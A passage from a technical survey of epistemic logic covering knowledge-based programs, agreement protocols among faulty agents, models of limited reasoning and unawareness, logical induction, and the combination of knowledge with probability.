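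The definition of an implementation deals with the circle as follows. Take any system X. Use X to decide every knowledge test, which turns the program Pg into an ordinary protocol Pg^X. Then collect all the runs that this protocol can produce in the given setting. If they are exactly the runs in X, so that

X = Runs(Pg^X),

then X represents the program and Pg^X implements it. X is a fixed point: the agents act on what they know in X, and their actions produce X.

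Such an equation can have one solution, several or none. Fagin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent who can see a bit that starts at 0, and whose only possible action is to set it to 1. Her program is "if you know that the bit will at some time be 1, set it to 1". If the only possible run is one where she never sets the bit, she does not know that it will be 1, so she leaves it alone. If the only possible run is one where she sets it in the first round, she knows that it will be 1, so she sets it. Both are solutions. She cannot wait and set it later, because her local state stays the same until she acts, so the result of the test cannot change before then.

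If the program is changed to "if you know that the bit will never be 1, set it to 1", it has no implementation. If she never sets the bit, she knows that it will never be 1 and should set it. If she always sets it in the first round, she doesn't know this and should leave it alone. If both runs are possible, she again doesn't know, so only the run where she does nothing can occur.

Both programs test for knowledge of the future. If a program's tests do not mention the future and every agent always knows the time, then the program has exactly one implementation in any reasonable setting. The proof builds the runs one round at a time. What an agent knows at time m depends only on what could have happened up to time m, so the runs built so far settle every test and determine the next actions. The muddy children's program meets these conditions, which is why the puzzle has a single answer. The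 conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because the bit-transmission program also has a unique implementation even though neither S nor R has a clock in the model of Knapp and colleagues.

Sanders objected in 1991 that a guarantee about a knowledge-based program can fail when the setting becomes more restricted. With an ordinary program, excluding some starting states only removes runs, so whatever was true of all the runs remains true. In Halpern's example of a knowledge-based program, "y never equals 1" is true when x may start with any value but false when x must start at 0. Halpern replied that this is a feature, and the bit-transmission problem supports his view. "S sends the bit at least once" holds when R needs the bit and fails when everyone already knows it, which is what a designer would want. Still, a proof that a knowledge-based program is correct in one setting does not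 automatically apply to a special case of that setting.

### A robot with an imperfect sensor

Programs with several implementations also come up in practice. *Applications of a logic of knowledge to motion planning under uncertainty* (Brafman, Latombe and colleagues, 1997) applies the logic to robots that are unsure where they are, and Fagin and colleagues base an example on this work. A robot starts at position 0 on a track and must stop in the goal region, which is positions 2, 3 and 4. In each round the environment either moves the robot one step forward or leaves it in place, and as long as the robot has not stopped, it will always move again eventually. Its sensor can be off by one in either direction, so at position 3 it may show 2, 3 or 4. The robot's local state is only the current reading, and its program is "if you know that you are in the goal region, stop".

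A reading of 3 means that the robot is at 2, 3 or 4, so it can safely stop. A reading of 4 seems to allow position 5, which is outside the region. This suggests the rule "stop at reading 3". The rule implements the program, but a robot that follows it may never stop. It could pass through positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with readings 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, and so leave the goal region without getting a reading of 3.

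The rule "stop at reading 3, 4 or 5" implements the same program. Under this rule the robot cannot get past position 4, because every possible reading there makes it stop. The table shows how the choice of rule changes what the robot can conclude from a reading.

| Reading | Possible positions if the robot stops only at 3 | Possible positions if it stops at 3, 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
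| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4 |
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 4 |

With the second rule, a robot that reads 4 knows that it is in the goal region, because it would have stopped before reaching position 5. It is also certain to stop eventually. These two rules are the only implementations. A rule of stopping on readings of 3 and 4 but not 5 would fail, for example, because the robot could pass position 4 on a reading of 5 and then stop at position 5 on a reading of 4.

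So "stop when you know you are in the goal region" ensures that the robot never stops in the wrong place, but doesn't guarantee that it stops. Giving the robot a clock solves the problem. After three rounds it can be no further than position 3, and a reading of 4 means that it is at least at 3, so it knows that it is at 3 and has to stop. This excludes the first rule and leaves only the implementation that always stops.

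### Finding an implementation

Guessing a set of reachable states, working out how the agents would act, and repeating this with the new set until nothing changes does not always find an implementation. Knapp and colleagues discuss a program on which this procedure fails. An agent cannot see a variable x, which starts at 0. If the agent knows that x ≠ 1, it may set x to 3, and if it knows that x ≠ 3, it may set x to 1. Suppose that 0 is the only reachable value. Then both tests are true, so 1 and 3 are reachable as well. With all three values reachable, both tests are false, so only 0 is reachable. The procedure alternates between these two sets forever, although the program has two implementations, one in which x can be 0 or 1 and another in which x can be 0 or 3. This can happen because agents know less when more states are reachable, and knowing less can either increase or reduce what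 they do.

Their remedy is to keep two sets, one of states that must be reachable and one of states that can be. A knowledge test counts as true only if the agent would pass it when considering the whole larger set, and as false only if the smaller set contains a counterexample. During the calculation, the smaller set can only grow and the larger can only shrink. If the two sets become equal, they give an implementation. For the program above they never do, which correctly shows that the program is ambiguous. Knapp and colleagues built a tool that works this way and applied it to the Java memory model, the rules about which values parallel threads in a Java program may read from shared memory.

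Checking every candidate quickly becomes impractical. A robot with 20 possible readings has 2^20, or about a million, possible stopping rules, and each extra reading doubles the number. In *Knowledge-based programs* (1997), Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi determined exactly how hard it is to decide whether a program has any implementation, or only one, when the setting has finitely many states. Halpern warns that even in such settings, finding the implementations can be difficult. *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (2013) gives a method for a more tractable case, a single agent that remembers everything it has observed. The method constructs an implementation whenever one exists.

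### Epistemic planning

AI planning research took a different approach with epistemic planners, which look for a sequence of actions that leads to a desired state of knowledge or that works despite what the agents do not know. In *Action representation and partially observable planning using epistemic logic*, Herzig, Lang and Marquis represent an agent's knowledge with formulas from a fragment of S5. They derive an action's effect on that knowledge from its effect on the world, and treat sensing as an action too. Their planner can reason forward from what the agent knows now or backward from the goal.

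In *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, Bolander and Andersen use event models, which also cover what agents know about each other. An event model lists the events that might be taking place and records which ones each agent can tell apart. When Alice looks under the cup and Bob watches her, the two possible events are that she sees heads and that she sees tails. Only Alice can tell them apart. The planner pairs every world with the events that could happen in it, and the pairs form a new Kripke structure, in which Alice knows the outcome and Bob knows that she does. This avoids the circle, because the modeller specifies in advance how each action looks to each agent. In a knowledge-based program, by contrast, agents can also learn from the fact that the others are following the program, as S learned from R's acknowledgement.

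### Agreement among faulty agents

The method's clearest successes are with agreement protocols. In the eventual Byzantine agreement problem, each of n agents prefers 0 or 1, and up to t of them may be faulty. All the nonfaulty agents must eventually decide on the same value, though not necessarily at the same time, and some agent must have preferred that value. In *Optimal Eventual Byzantine Agreement Protocols with Omission Failures*, Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden (2023) consider faulty agents that may fail to send some of their messages but otherwise follow the protocol.

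It would be natural to decide 0 as soon as one hears that somebody prefers 0, but this can go wrong. Suppose agent 1 is faulty and prefers 0, and everyone else prefers 1. If agent 1 stays silent, the others must eventually decide 1, since for all they know everyone prefers 1. But agent 1 might break its silence just before agent 2 decides, and send its preference to agent 3 alone. Agent 2 would then decide 1 and agent 3 would decide 0. Alpturer and colleagues therefore use this program for agents that have not yet decided:

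- Decide 0 if you prefer 0, or if you know that someone has just decided 0.
- Otherwise, decide 1 if you know that nobody is deciding 0 now.
- Otherwise, wait.

A 0 now spreads only along a chain in which each agent decides 0 one round after the agent before it. Agent 1's late message does not count, because agent 1 decided 0 in the first round. Alpturer and colleagues proved that every implementation of this program is correct, whatever other information the agents exchange.

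They replaced the knowledge tests with tests on local states so that a computer could run the protocol. In one version, every undecided agent that prefers 1 reports this in each round. If an agent is about to decide 0 after m rounds, the chain leading to it already contains m other agents, none of which sent such a report in the last round. An agent that has just received more than n − m reports therefore knows that there is no such chain, and can decide 1. No other protocol that exchanges the same information decides at least as early in every case and earlier in some.

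Sending so little information can delay a decision. Suppose 20 agents all prefer 1, and 10 of them are faulty and never send anything. With the counting protocol, the rest decide in round 12. If the agents instead sent each other everything they had observed, the nonfaulty ones would know after one round who was faulty, and would have common knowledge of it after two. They could then decide in round 3. Adding a test for this common knowledge gives a program that is optimal with full information too. Alpturer and colleagues showed that agents can carry it out in polynomial time, which solved a problem that had been open for more than 20 years.

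Others have applied the same approach to simultaneous agreement when agents may crash. Dwork and Moses's protocol decides as early as possible, but agents have to send each other lists of failed agents. In *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange (Extended Abstract)*, Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues (2025) replace the lists with a single number, an estimate of how much time the failures so far have saved. Their protocol decides at most one round later than Dwork and Moses's. Each agent's work per round grows in proportion to n instead of n times t, and message size no longer grows with t.

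Deriving such protocols by hand is laborious, and since the early 2000s researchers have built model checkers for knowledge to automate part of the work. These programs determine whether a formula about knowledge and time holds in a finite model of a protocol and its environment. People have used them on security protocols, hardware protocols and problems in AI. In *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols*, Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden (2025) used one called MCK to test whether agents in published agreement protocols decide as soon as they have the necessary knowledge. In several cases the agents could have decided earlier. MCK also generated optimal protocols from the knowledge-based programs, but only for small numbers of agents, and these results do not prove anything about larger numbers. Automation cannot remove the difficulty for some kinds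 of failure. If faulty agents may fail to receive messages as well as to send them, an optimal protocol for simultaneous agreement with full information requires the agents to solve NP-hard problems while it runs.

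## From 1985: agents with limited reasoning and limited awareness

An agent that must solve NP-hard problems while a protocol runs will usually be too slow, even though it already knows the answers in the possible-worlds sense. Possible-worlds models describe what information an agent has, but not how hard that information is to use or whether the agent has the concepts to understand it. In 1985 Fagin and Halpern presented the first version of a model for agents limited in both ways.

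### Why the models make agents omniscient

Logical omniscience follows from the truth condition for K. Suppose an agent knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ. Then φ and φ ⇒ ψ are both true at every world she considers possible. The ordinary laws of logic hold at each of these worlds, so ψ is true there too, and she knows ψ. She also knows every tautology, because a tautology is true at every world. The argument works for any possibility relation, so weakening the introspection axioms does not remove logical omniscience. It also works however long the proof from φ to ψ is.

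Assuming that a processor "knows" the prime factors of a number it has stored does no harm in an impossibility proof, because if even an omniscient agent lacks some piece of knowledge, a limited agent lacks it too. But in cryptography the same assumption gives the wrong result. In the RSA cipher, the public key contains a number N that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who has the primes can read the messages. In every world that an eavesdropper considers possible after seeing N, N has the same factors, so in the model she knows them and the content of every message she intercepts. The cipher therefore protects nothing in the model, though in practice it is safe as long as nobody can factor N.

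### Four remedies

In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella compare four ways to avoid this. Each changes the condition under which Kφ ("the agent knows φ") is true at a world w.

- **Listed sentences.** The modeller gives each world w a list of sentences. Kφ is true at w if and only if φ is on the list.
- **Awareness.** The modeller gives each world w a set A(w) of sentences that the agent is aware of. Kφ is true at w if and only if φ is in A(w) and is also true at every world the agent considers possible. This is Fagin and Halpern's proposal, which they published in full in 1988.
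- **Algorithmic knowledge.** The agent has an algorithm that answers "Yes", "No" or "?" when given a sentence. Kφ is true if and only if the answer for φ is "Yes". Halpern, Moses and Vardi proposed this in 1994.
- **Impossible worlds.** The agent may consider possible some worlds where the laws of logic fail. For each impossible world the modeller simply lists the sentences that are true there, which may include both p and ¬p, or neither. Kφ is true at an ordinary world if and only if φ is true at every world the agent considers possible, ordinary or not.

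Fagin and Halpern kept the old operator K_i, which they called implicit knowledge, and added A_i for awareness and X_i for explicit knowledge, with

X_i φ ⇔ K_i φ ∧ A_i φ.

Fagin and Halpern deliberately left the meaning of "aware" open. It can mean that the agent is familiar with all the basic statements in φ, or that she can work out whether φ is true within a certain time. Under the second meaning, the eavesdropper knows the factors of N implicitly but not explicitly.

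### What the remedies can represent

For any finite set F of sentences, however strange, and any consistent set G of statements about the facts, each of the four approaches has a model where everything in G is true and the agent knows exactly the sentences in F.

The proof is short. With listed sentences, we list F. With algorithmic knowledge, we choose an algorithm that answers "Yes" to exactly the members of F. With impossible worlds, we let the agent consider only one world possible, an impossible one where exactly the members of F are true. With awareness, we let her consider no world possible. Every sentence is then trivially true at every world she considers possible, so she knows exactly the sentences she is aware of, and we set A(w) = F.

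With this freedom, no axiom of knowledge holds in general. The distribution axiom fails because F may contain p and p ⇒ q but not q. Axiom T fails because F may contain a falsehood, and positive introspection fails because F may contain p but not Kp. Halpern and Pucella prove that the only valid principles are those of propositional logic, with each sentence of the form Kφ treated as a basic statement. So a model of this general kind gives no information about the agent's knowledge beyond what the modeller put in.

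The approaches stop being equivalent under the KD45 axioms for belief, which require the agent to consider at least one ordinary world possible. In an awareness model, everything she believes must then be true together at some ordinary world, so her beliefs cannot contradict each other, even in a way that nobody has noticed. This makes it hard to model Gottlob Frege, who believed his axioms for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. Lists and algorithms can still represent him, because they determine his beliefs without using worlds. Impossible worlds can also represent him if the model allows every world he considers possible to be an impossible one.

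If at least one of the worlds an agent considers possible has to be ordinary, the impossible-worlds approach is in one respect stricter than the awareness approach, because an agent who knows that she knows ψ must then know ψ. In an awareness model this inference can fail, since she may be aware of the sentence "I know ψ" without being aware of ψ itself.

Adding probability widens the difference between awareness models and models with impossible worlds, because probabilities must be assigned to worlds. In an awareness model, they are assigned to ordinary worlds. A particular number n is prime at all of these or at none, so "n is prime" has probability 1 or 0. Awareness can prevent the agent from explicitly knowing this, but it cannot give her a probability of 1/3. A model with impossible worlds can, by giving total probability 1/3 to worlds where n is prime and 2/3 to worlds where it is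 not, with one of these groups being impossible. But again hardly any laws hold. Each sentence has a probability between 0 and 1, yet the probabilities of φ and ¬φ may add up to more than 1 (if both are true at some impossible world) or to less (if neither is).

### Choosing a remedy

Since the general theory constrains so little, the choice depends on why the agent falls short of omniscience. Algorithmic knowledge works well when we know how she reasons. Security researchers commonly assume an attacker of the kind that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described in 1983, who can take messages apart and decrypt them with keys he has, but cannot break the cipher. Pucella, in *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, writes these abilities as rules:

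- If the attacker has received a message, he has it.
- If he has an encrypted message and the key that decrypts it, he has its content.
- If he has two messages joined together, he has each of them.

Suppose the attacker intercepts three items: a secret encrypted with key 1, the key that undoes key 1 (itself encrypted with key 2), and the key that undoes key 2. He can use the third item to decrypt the second, and then use the result to decrypt the first. Without the third item, he cannot derive the secret under the rules. A designer can then state the goal of a protocol with both kinds of knowledge: Alice implicitly knows that the attacker does not explicitly know the secret. Fixing the rules also means that explicit knowledge again follows some logical laws, because each rule yields an axiom about it.

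If Alice does not know which algorithm an eavesdropper, Eve, is using, she can use an awareness model. Eve is aware of the message's content in some worlds and not in others, and Alice assigns a probability to each group of worlds without modelling how Eve might have decrypted the message.

Halpern and Pucella prefer impossible worlds for modelling someone like Alice, who is wondering whether n is prime. An awareness model describes her from outside, with a single world where n is, say, prime and a note that she cannot work this out. From her own point of view, n could be prime or composite. It is hard to decide which impossible worlds to include, and Halpern and Pucella suggest that people describe worlds by a recipe without examining each one. If Alice cares about k numbers, the recipe "each of them is prime or composite" gives 2^k worlds, all but one of them impossible, and she discards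 worlds as she calculates. Similarly, a rule book may let female students play sports and forbid female faculty to do so. A woman who is a student and also faculty then both has permission and lacks it, and whoever wrote the rules may never have considered that case.

One can also limit one kind of reasoning and leave the rest intact. *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) gives each agent a depth, the number of nested levels of "she knows that he knows" she can handle. An agent knows φ if φ is true at every world she considers possible and has no more nested levels than her depth. Most of S5 survives in a modified form. Hearing an announcement uses up depth, and an agent who is too shallow for an announcement does not take it in. To solve the muddy children puzzle with k muddy children, a child needs a depth of at least k−1 and must know that she has it. These conditions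 are sufficient if she also knows that another child has a depth of at least k−2, and so on.

In *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, Kubono and Tojo (2025) object to Fagin and Halpern's definition of explicit knowledge. They imagine an examiner asking two students whether a certain angle is 30 degrees. Both have learned the necessary geometry, but one does not have the exterior angle theorem in mind and so misses a step of the proof. The answer follows from what she implicitly knows, and the question has made her aware of the sentence "the angle is 30 degrees". By the definition, she explicitly knows that the sentence is true, though she cannot answer the question.

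Kubono and Tojo solve this by also treating two worlds as indistinguishable when they differ only in statements the agent is unaware of. The agent then explicitly knows a statement only if it is true in every world she can reach from the actual one through a chain of either kind of indistinguishability. The student cannot distinguish the actual world from one where the missing step is false, because she is not thinking about that step. In that second world, she cannot rule out a third where the angle is not 30 degrees, so she does not explicitly know the answer.

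The objection succeeds if awareness means having a sentence in mind. If it means being able to work out whether the sentence is true, the student was never aware of the answer, and the original definition gives the right result. But then the modeller has to decide in advance which sentences the student can work out, whereas the newer definition derives this from the concepts the student has.

### Knowing that one is unaware

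Economists mostly use "unaware" for someone who lacks a concept. In their models an agent is typically aware of a sentence exactly when she is aware of every basic statement in it, and she reasons perfectly with the concepts she has. This leaves out cases like that of a family doctor who refers a patient to a cancer specialist and knows that the specialist is aware of treatments she herself is not. She cannot name one, because then she would be aware of it.

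Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, express this by adding "there is a sentence x" (∃x) to Fagin and Halpern's logic. If the doctor is agent 1 and the specialist agent 2, then

X_1 ∃x(A_2 x ∧ ¬A_1 x).

That is, the doctor explicitly knows that there is some sentence that the specialist is aware of and she is not. Because ∃x is inside the knowledge operator, it can be a different sentence in each world she considers possible. If ∃x came before the operator, there would have to be one particular sentence that she knew the specialist was aware of and she was not.

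The variable x stands only for sentences that do not contain "there is" or "for all". Without this restriction, the truth of "every sentence is true" would depend on itself. The logic has a complete set of axioms, but no algorithm can decide for every sentence whether it is valid.

In this version an agent could not be unsure whether she was aware of everything. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern, 2009) removed this restriction by letting different worlds have different languages. An agent who is aware of every sentence in the actual world's language can then consider it possible that she is in a world with a richer language. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) combines this style of quantification with probabilities.

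Economists who prefer Aumann's sets of states to sentences ran into a more basic problem. In 1998 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that a standard state space leaves no room for unawareness. They made three assumptions about an agent who is unaware of an event E:

- She does not know E, and does not know that she does not know it.
- She is also unaware that she is unaware of E.
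- She never knows that she is unaware of E.

Let U be the event that she is unaware of E, and suppose that U occurs. Then she is unaware of U, so she does not know that she does not know U. But by the last assumption she never knows U, so "she does not know U" is true at every state. Agents in a standard model know everything that is true at every state, including this, so U cannot occur.

Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper avoided this in 2006 by using many state spaces, ordered from poorer to richer vocabularies. Suppose an investor has never thought about Amazon's earnings. The actual state describes both the stock market index and Amazon, but the states he considers possible belong to a poorer space and describe only the index. "Amazon's earnings will rise or they will not" is true at every state that can express it, but he does not know it because none of the states he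 considers possible can express it.

Halpern showed that, under natural assumptions, the same axioms characterise this state-space model and the logical one for statements without quantifiers. The state-space model is more convenient for game theorists, who already work with events. Halpern and Rêgo's language can also express the doctor's reason for making the referral.

Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, also objects to the state-space model's definition of unawareness. Heifetz and his co-authors define an agent as unaware of E when she neither knows E nor knows that she does not know it. But an investor may be sure that he knows a firm is profitable when in fact its accounts are fraudulent. He does not know that it is profitable, since it isn't, and he does not know that he doesn't know. By the definition he is unaware of the firm's profitability, even though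 he is thinking about it. Holliday therefore represents awareness separately from knowledge, and avoids the 1998 theorem's conclusion by slightly weakening its first assumption. In his model the investor can be aware of the profits, wrong about them, and unaware of the type of fraud that explains his mistake.

A short argument in Rathke's *Knowing that you do not know everything* (2026) seems to threaten the doctor's knowledge as well. Let Ω be the set of all states, KΩ the event that the agent knows Ω, and ¬KΩ the event that she does not. Rathke assumes that whatever she knows is true, and that if she knows an event she knows every event that contains it. If she knew ¬KΩ, then ¬KΩ would be true. But Ω contains ¬KΩ, so she would also know Ω, which contradicts ¬KΩ. She therefore never knows ¬KΩ, and Rathke concludes that she cannot know whether she knows everything.

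The proof does not support a conclusion that strong. If KΩ is true at every state, then KΩ is the same event as Ω, and she does know it. The proof only rules out knowing that one does not know Ω. The doctor's case is different, because someone can explicitly know a sentence without explicitly knowing everything that follows from it.

Agents can also be unaware of each other. In *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness*, Naumov and Pavlova (2025) treat awareness of another agent as a form of knowledge and distinguish two kinds. Ann leaves a museum and sees a parked car, but cannot tell that it is an unmarked police car. She also gets a message that her self-driving taxi has arrived, but it is out of sight around the corner. She is aware of the police car as an object (*de re*) because the same car is present in every world she considers possible. She is aware of the taxi only under a description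 (*de dicto*) because each of those worlds contains a taxi near the museum, but not always the same one. The difference matters for rules of conduct. For example, an autopilot that must stop for an approaching emergency vehicle should do so when it detects a siren, even if it cannot tell which vehicle the siren belongs to.

### Actions the agent does not know about

An agent can be unaware of some of its own possible actions, and this has practical consequences. A Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice, consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each such step. Learning algorithms usually assume that the agent knows which actions are available and only has to find out what they do. But someone playing a new video game may not know every move, and a humanoid robot with more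 than 20 joints has far more useful sequences of movements than its designers could list.

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) adds an action called "explore" to the Markov decision process, which may reveal a new action. Its chance of success is D(j, t), where j is the number of actions still undiscovered in the current state and t−1 is the number of explorations there that have failed. For someone feeling for the power button on a new phone, the chance rises with t, because less of the surface remains to be searched. For someone trying inputs at random, it stays constant. For someone looking for a proof, it may fall, since each failure makes it more likely that there is nothing to find.

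Assume that exploring is never certain to succeed, and that having more undiscovered actions never makes discovery harder. The agent can then learn to act near-optimally if the infinite sum D(1,1) + D(1,2) + D(1,3) + … grows without limit. If the sum is finite, no algorithm can guarantee this when the best action is one she has yet to discover. (If there is only one state, the negative result uses D(j, t) for the actual number j of missing actions.)

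This is because the chance of t failures in a row is the product of 1 − D(1,1), 1 − D(1,2) and so on up to 1 − D(1,t). This product shrinks to zero if the sum is infinite, and otherwise levels off above zero.

| Chance of success on the t-th exploration | Sum | Chance of still having found nothing after 99 explorations | After 9,999 explorations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | Infinite | 0.003% | Practically 0 |
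| 1/(t+1) | Infinite | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1/(t+1)² | Finite | 50.5% | 50.005% |

In the last row, the probability that the agent has found nothing never falls below one half, however long she looks. Knowing that exactly one action is missing, and what its reward is, does not help her find it. A mathematician may likewise know how much a proof that P ≠ NP would be worth and still be unable to find one.

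When learning is possible, Halpern and colleagues' URMAX algorithm achieves it. URMAX extends an earlier algorithm, R-MAX, which assigns the highest possible reward to any action it has not tried often enough, and so keeps trying that action until it has good estimates. URMAX also explores in each state until the values D(1, t) add up to at least ln(4N/δ), where N is an upper bound on the number of states and δ is the risk of failure the agent will accept. Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), the chance of missing an action is then at most δ/(4N). The agent does not need to know in advance how many states or actions there are, because URMAX can start with guesses and raise them.

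How long this takes depends on how fast the sum grows. If it grows like the logarithm of the number of explorations, the time is polynomial in 1/δ, but if it grows only like the logarithm of that logarithm, the time is exponential. Halpern and colleagues advise engineers to design a robot's actions by hand in such cases. The main weakness of the approach is that the agent must be given D. That is reasonable for a search through a finite set of control settings, as in learning to fly a helicopter, but the mathematician can hardly know her chances so exactly.

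### Probabilities for unproved sentences

The mathematician also has to judge how likely a conjecture is before she has a proof. With impossible worlds she can give it a probability of 1/3, but any other number would be just as acceptable. The model also has no rule for changing the number as she calculates. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors proposed a standard that such probabilities should meet over time.

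Garrabrant and his co-authors treat probabilities as market prices. Each day the reasoner sets prices between 0 and 1 for sentences of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, and a theorem prover gradually settles more sentences. A trader is any strategy for buying and selling that a computer can carry out in polynomial time. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without end. A reasoner that no trader can exploit is called a logical inductor. They proved that a computable logical inductor exists. Their algorithm simulates more and more traders, and each day looks for prices at which those traders, taken together, can gain almost nothing.

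Suppose a fast program prints an endless list of theorems, and their proofs soon become too long to find in time. If the reasoner kept pricing the nth theorem below 0.9 on day n, a trader could buy the underpriced theorems and profit each time a proof appeared. So the price of the nth theorem on day n must approach 1, possibly long before anyone proves it. If no efficient trader can find a pattern in very remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is 7" must approach 1/10 for those digits. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability.

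Logical induction restores much of what the impossible-worlds approach gives up, but only in the long run. A logical inductor's probabilities for the first million days could be replaced with arbitrary numbers and it would still meet the standard, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. Dolev and Yao's few rules are more useful for deciding today whether an attacker can read a message. Logical induction also takes the language of arithmetic as given, so the reasoner can eventually assign a probability to every sentence and, unlike the doctor or the video-game player, never lacks a concept.

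## 1988 to 1996: combining knowledge with probability

A logical inductor gives probabilities to statements of arithmetic. Most agents are also uncertain about things no calculation can settle, such as whether a message has arrived. In 1988 Fagin and Halpern presented a model of such agents that combines possible worlds with probabilities.

### Possible worlds with probabilities

At each world s in their structures, each agent i has a set K_i(s) of worlds she considers possible, as before, and a probability space P_i(s) on a set S_i(s) of worlds, called the sample space.

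Let w_i(φ) stand for the probability that agent i gives to φ. The statement w_i(φ) ≥ 0.9 is true at s if the worlds in S_i(s) where φ holds have a total probability of at least 0.9 in the space P_i(s). "Agent i knows that the probability of φ is at least 0.9" is then

K_i(w_i(φ) ≥ 0.9),

which is true at s if w_i(φ) ≥ 0.9 is true at every world in K_i(s).

An agent's probability space may differ between the worlds she considers possible, so she can be unsure about a probability. *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief, and Certainty* (Halpern, 2013), first presented in 1989, gives the example of someone tossing a coin that is either fair or biased, with a 1/3 chance of heads if it is biased. The tosser does not know whether the probability of heads is 1/2 or 1/3, but knows that it is at least 1/3.

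Fagin and Halpern studied several conditions linking the possible worlds to the probabilities. *A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* (2019) restates three of them:

- **Consistency.** S_i(s) lies inside K_i(s), so an agent gives no probability to worlds she has ruled out. If she knows φ, she therefore gives it probability 1.
- **Objectivity.** At any given world, all agents have the same probability space. This suits events whose probabilities are common knowledge.
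- **Known probabilities.** An agent has the same probability space at every world she considers possible, so she always knows her own probabilities. The man with the unidentified coin does not meet this condition.

### A coin that has already landed

Alice tosses a fair coin and looks at it. Bob and Carol know that the coin is fair but do not see how it landed. In *Knowledge and Probability in Distributed Systems*, Halpern describes two standard answers to what probability Bob should now give to heads. One is 1/2, because it was 1/2 before the toss and Bob has learned nothing since to change it. The other is that the probability is either 0 or 1, since the coin has already landed, but Bob does not know which.

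Fagin and Halpern's language can express both answers. Let H and T be the worlds where the coin shows heads and tails, and let h stand for "the coin shows heads". If Bob's sample space is {H, T} at both worlds, then K_Bob(w_Bob(h) = 1/2) is true. If it is {H} at H and {T} at T, he knows that w_Bob(h) is 0 or 1 but does not know which. The answer 1/2 satisfies the condition that Bob knows his own probabilities, while "0 or 1" satisfies objectivity because it gives Bob the same sample space as Alice.

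In *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries*, Halpern and Tuttle (1993) argued that the right answer depends on whom Bob is betting against. Suppose he accepts every even-money bet on heads. Carol has not seen the coin, so she cannot make her offers depend on how it landed, and Bob breaks even on average. Alice has seen the coin, so she can choose to offer the bet only when it landed tails, and then Bob always loses. No odds would make a bet on heads against her safe for him. The right probability is therefore 1/2 for a bet with Carol and "0 or 1" for a bet with Alice.

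In general, Bob's sample space contains the worlds that fit both his own information and his opponent's. He then knows that the probability of an event is at least α if a bet on it at the corresponding odds is safe, meaning that he will not lose on average whatever strategy the opponent follows. This definition fits cryptography and distributed computing, where researchers already ask what a protocol guarantees against an opponent with particular information. It may still seem strange for the probability to depend on the opponent, since Bob's evidence about the coin is the same in both cases.

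An agent without a clock has a further problem, because the opponent may choose when to bet. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin ten times, and Bob, who cannot tell how many tosses there have been, will accept an even-money bet that the latest one landed heads. An opponent who is watching can wait for tails before offering the bet. She will get that chance unless all ten tosses land heads, which has probability 1/1,024.

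In *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, Halpern returned to the problem of timing. Sleeping Beauty is woken once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she cannot tell the awakenings apart. If she wins a dollar each time she correctly says how the coin landed, she should say tails. If the most she can win in the whole experiment is one dollar, heads and tails are equally good answers. Halpern argues that when an agent does not know the time, it is less clear which betting game should determine her probabilities.

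### Choices without a probability

In many systems, some events have known probabilities and others do not. Michael Rabin's test for prime numbers makes random choices and has a small chance of giving the wrong answer. The algorithm's design sets the probabilities of those choices, but there is no obvious probability that someone will test 127,531. Inventing one would weaken the analysis, because an algorithm that always failed on that number could still have a low average error rate over all inputs.

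Halpern and Tuttle therefore divide the runs into separate probability spaces, one for each input. They imagine that an adversary picks the input and that chance determines only the algorithm's random choices. Proving the algorithm reliable then means showing that it gives the right answer with high probability in every space.

This is a problem when an agent wants to learn about the choice that has no probability. *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* (2014) considers a case where Alice has chosen either a fair coin or a double-headed one, and Bob does not know which. He knows that the probability of heads on the next toss is 1/2 if the coin is fair and 1 if it is double-headed. If he sees 100 heads in a row, the analysis still gives the probability of heads as 1/2 or 1, although he has very strong evidence that the coin is double-headed.

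*Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* deals with this by treating the choice of coin as a hypothesis and the tosses as evidence about it. Ten heads in a row have probability 1 if the coin is double-headed and 1/1,024 if it is fair, so they favour the double-headed coin by 1,024 to 1. To turn this into a probability that the coin is double-headed, Bob needs a prior probability α, and the result is

α / (α + (1 − α)/1,024).

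This is about 51% if α is one in a thousand, and about 0.1% if α is one in a million. Without a prior, Bob can therefore report how strong his evidence is, but not how likely the coin is to be double-headed.

### Knowledge and certainty

Halpern calls probability 1 "certainty" and keeps it separate from knowledge. An agent who knows φ gives it probability 1, but an agent can also be certain of something false. He therefore defines knowledge using a separate set of possible worlds rather than as probability 1.

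Suppose Bob is going to toss a fair coin until it lands heads. The world where this first happens on toss n has probability 1/2^n. These probabilities add up to 1, which leaves 0 for the world where every toss lands tails. Bob is certain that the coin will eventually land heads, but he does not know it, because he considers the all-tails world possible. If that is the actual world, he is certain of something false. Similarly, a program that stops with probability 1 may have a run in which it never stops, and a designer who needs a guarantee has to rule that run out.

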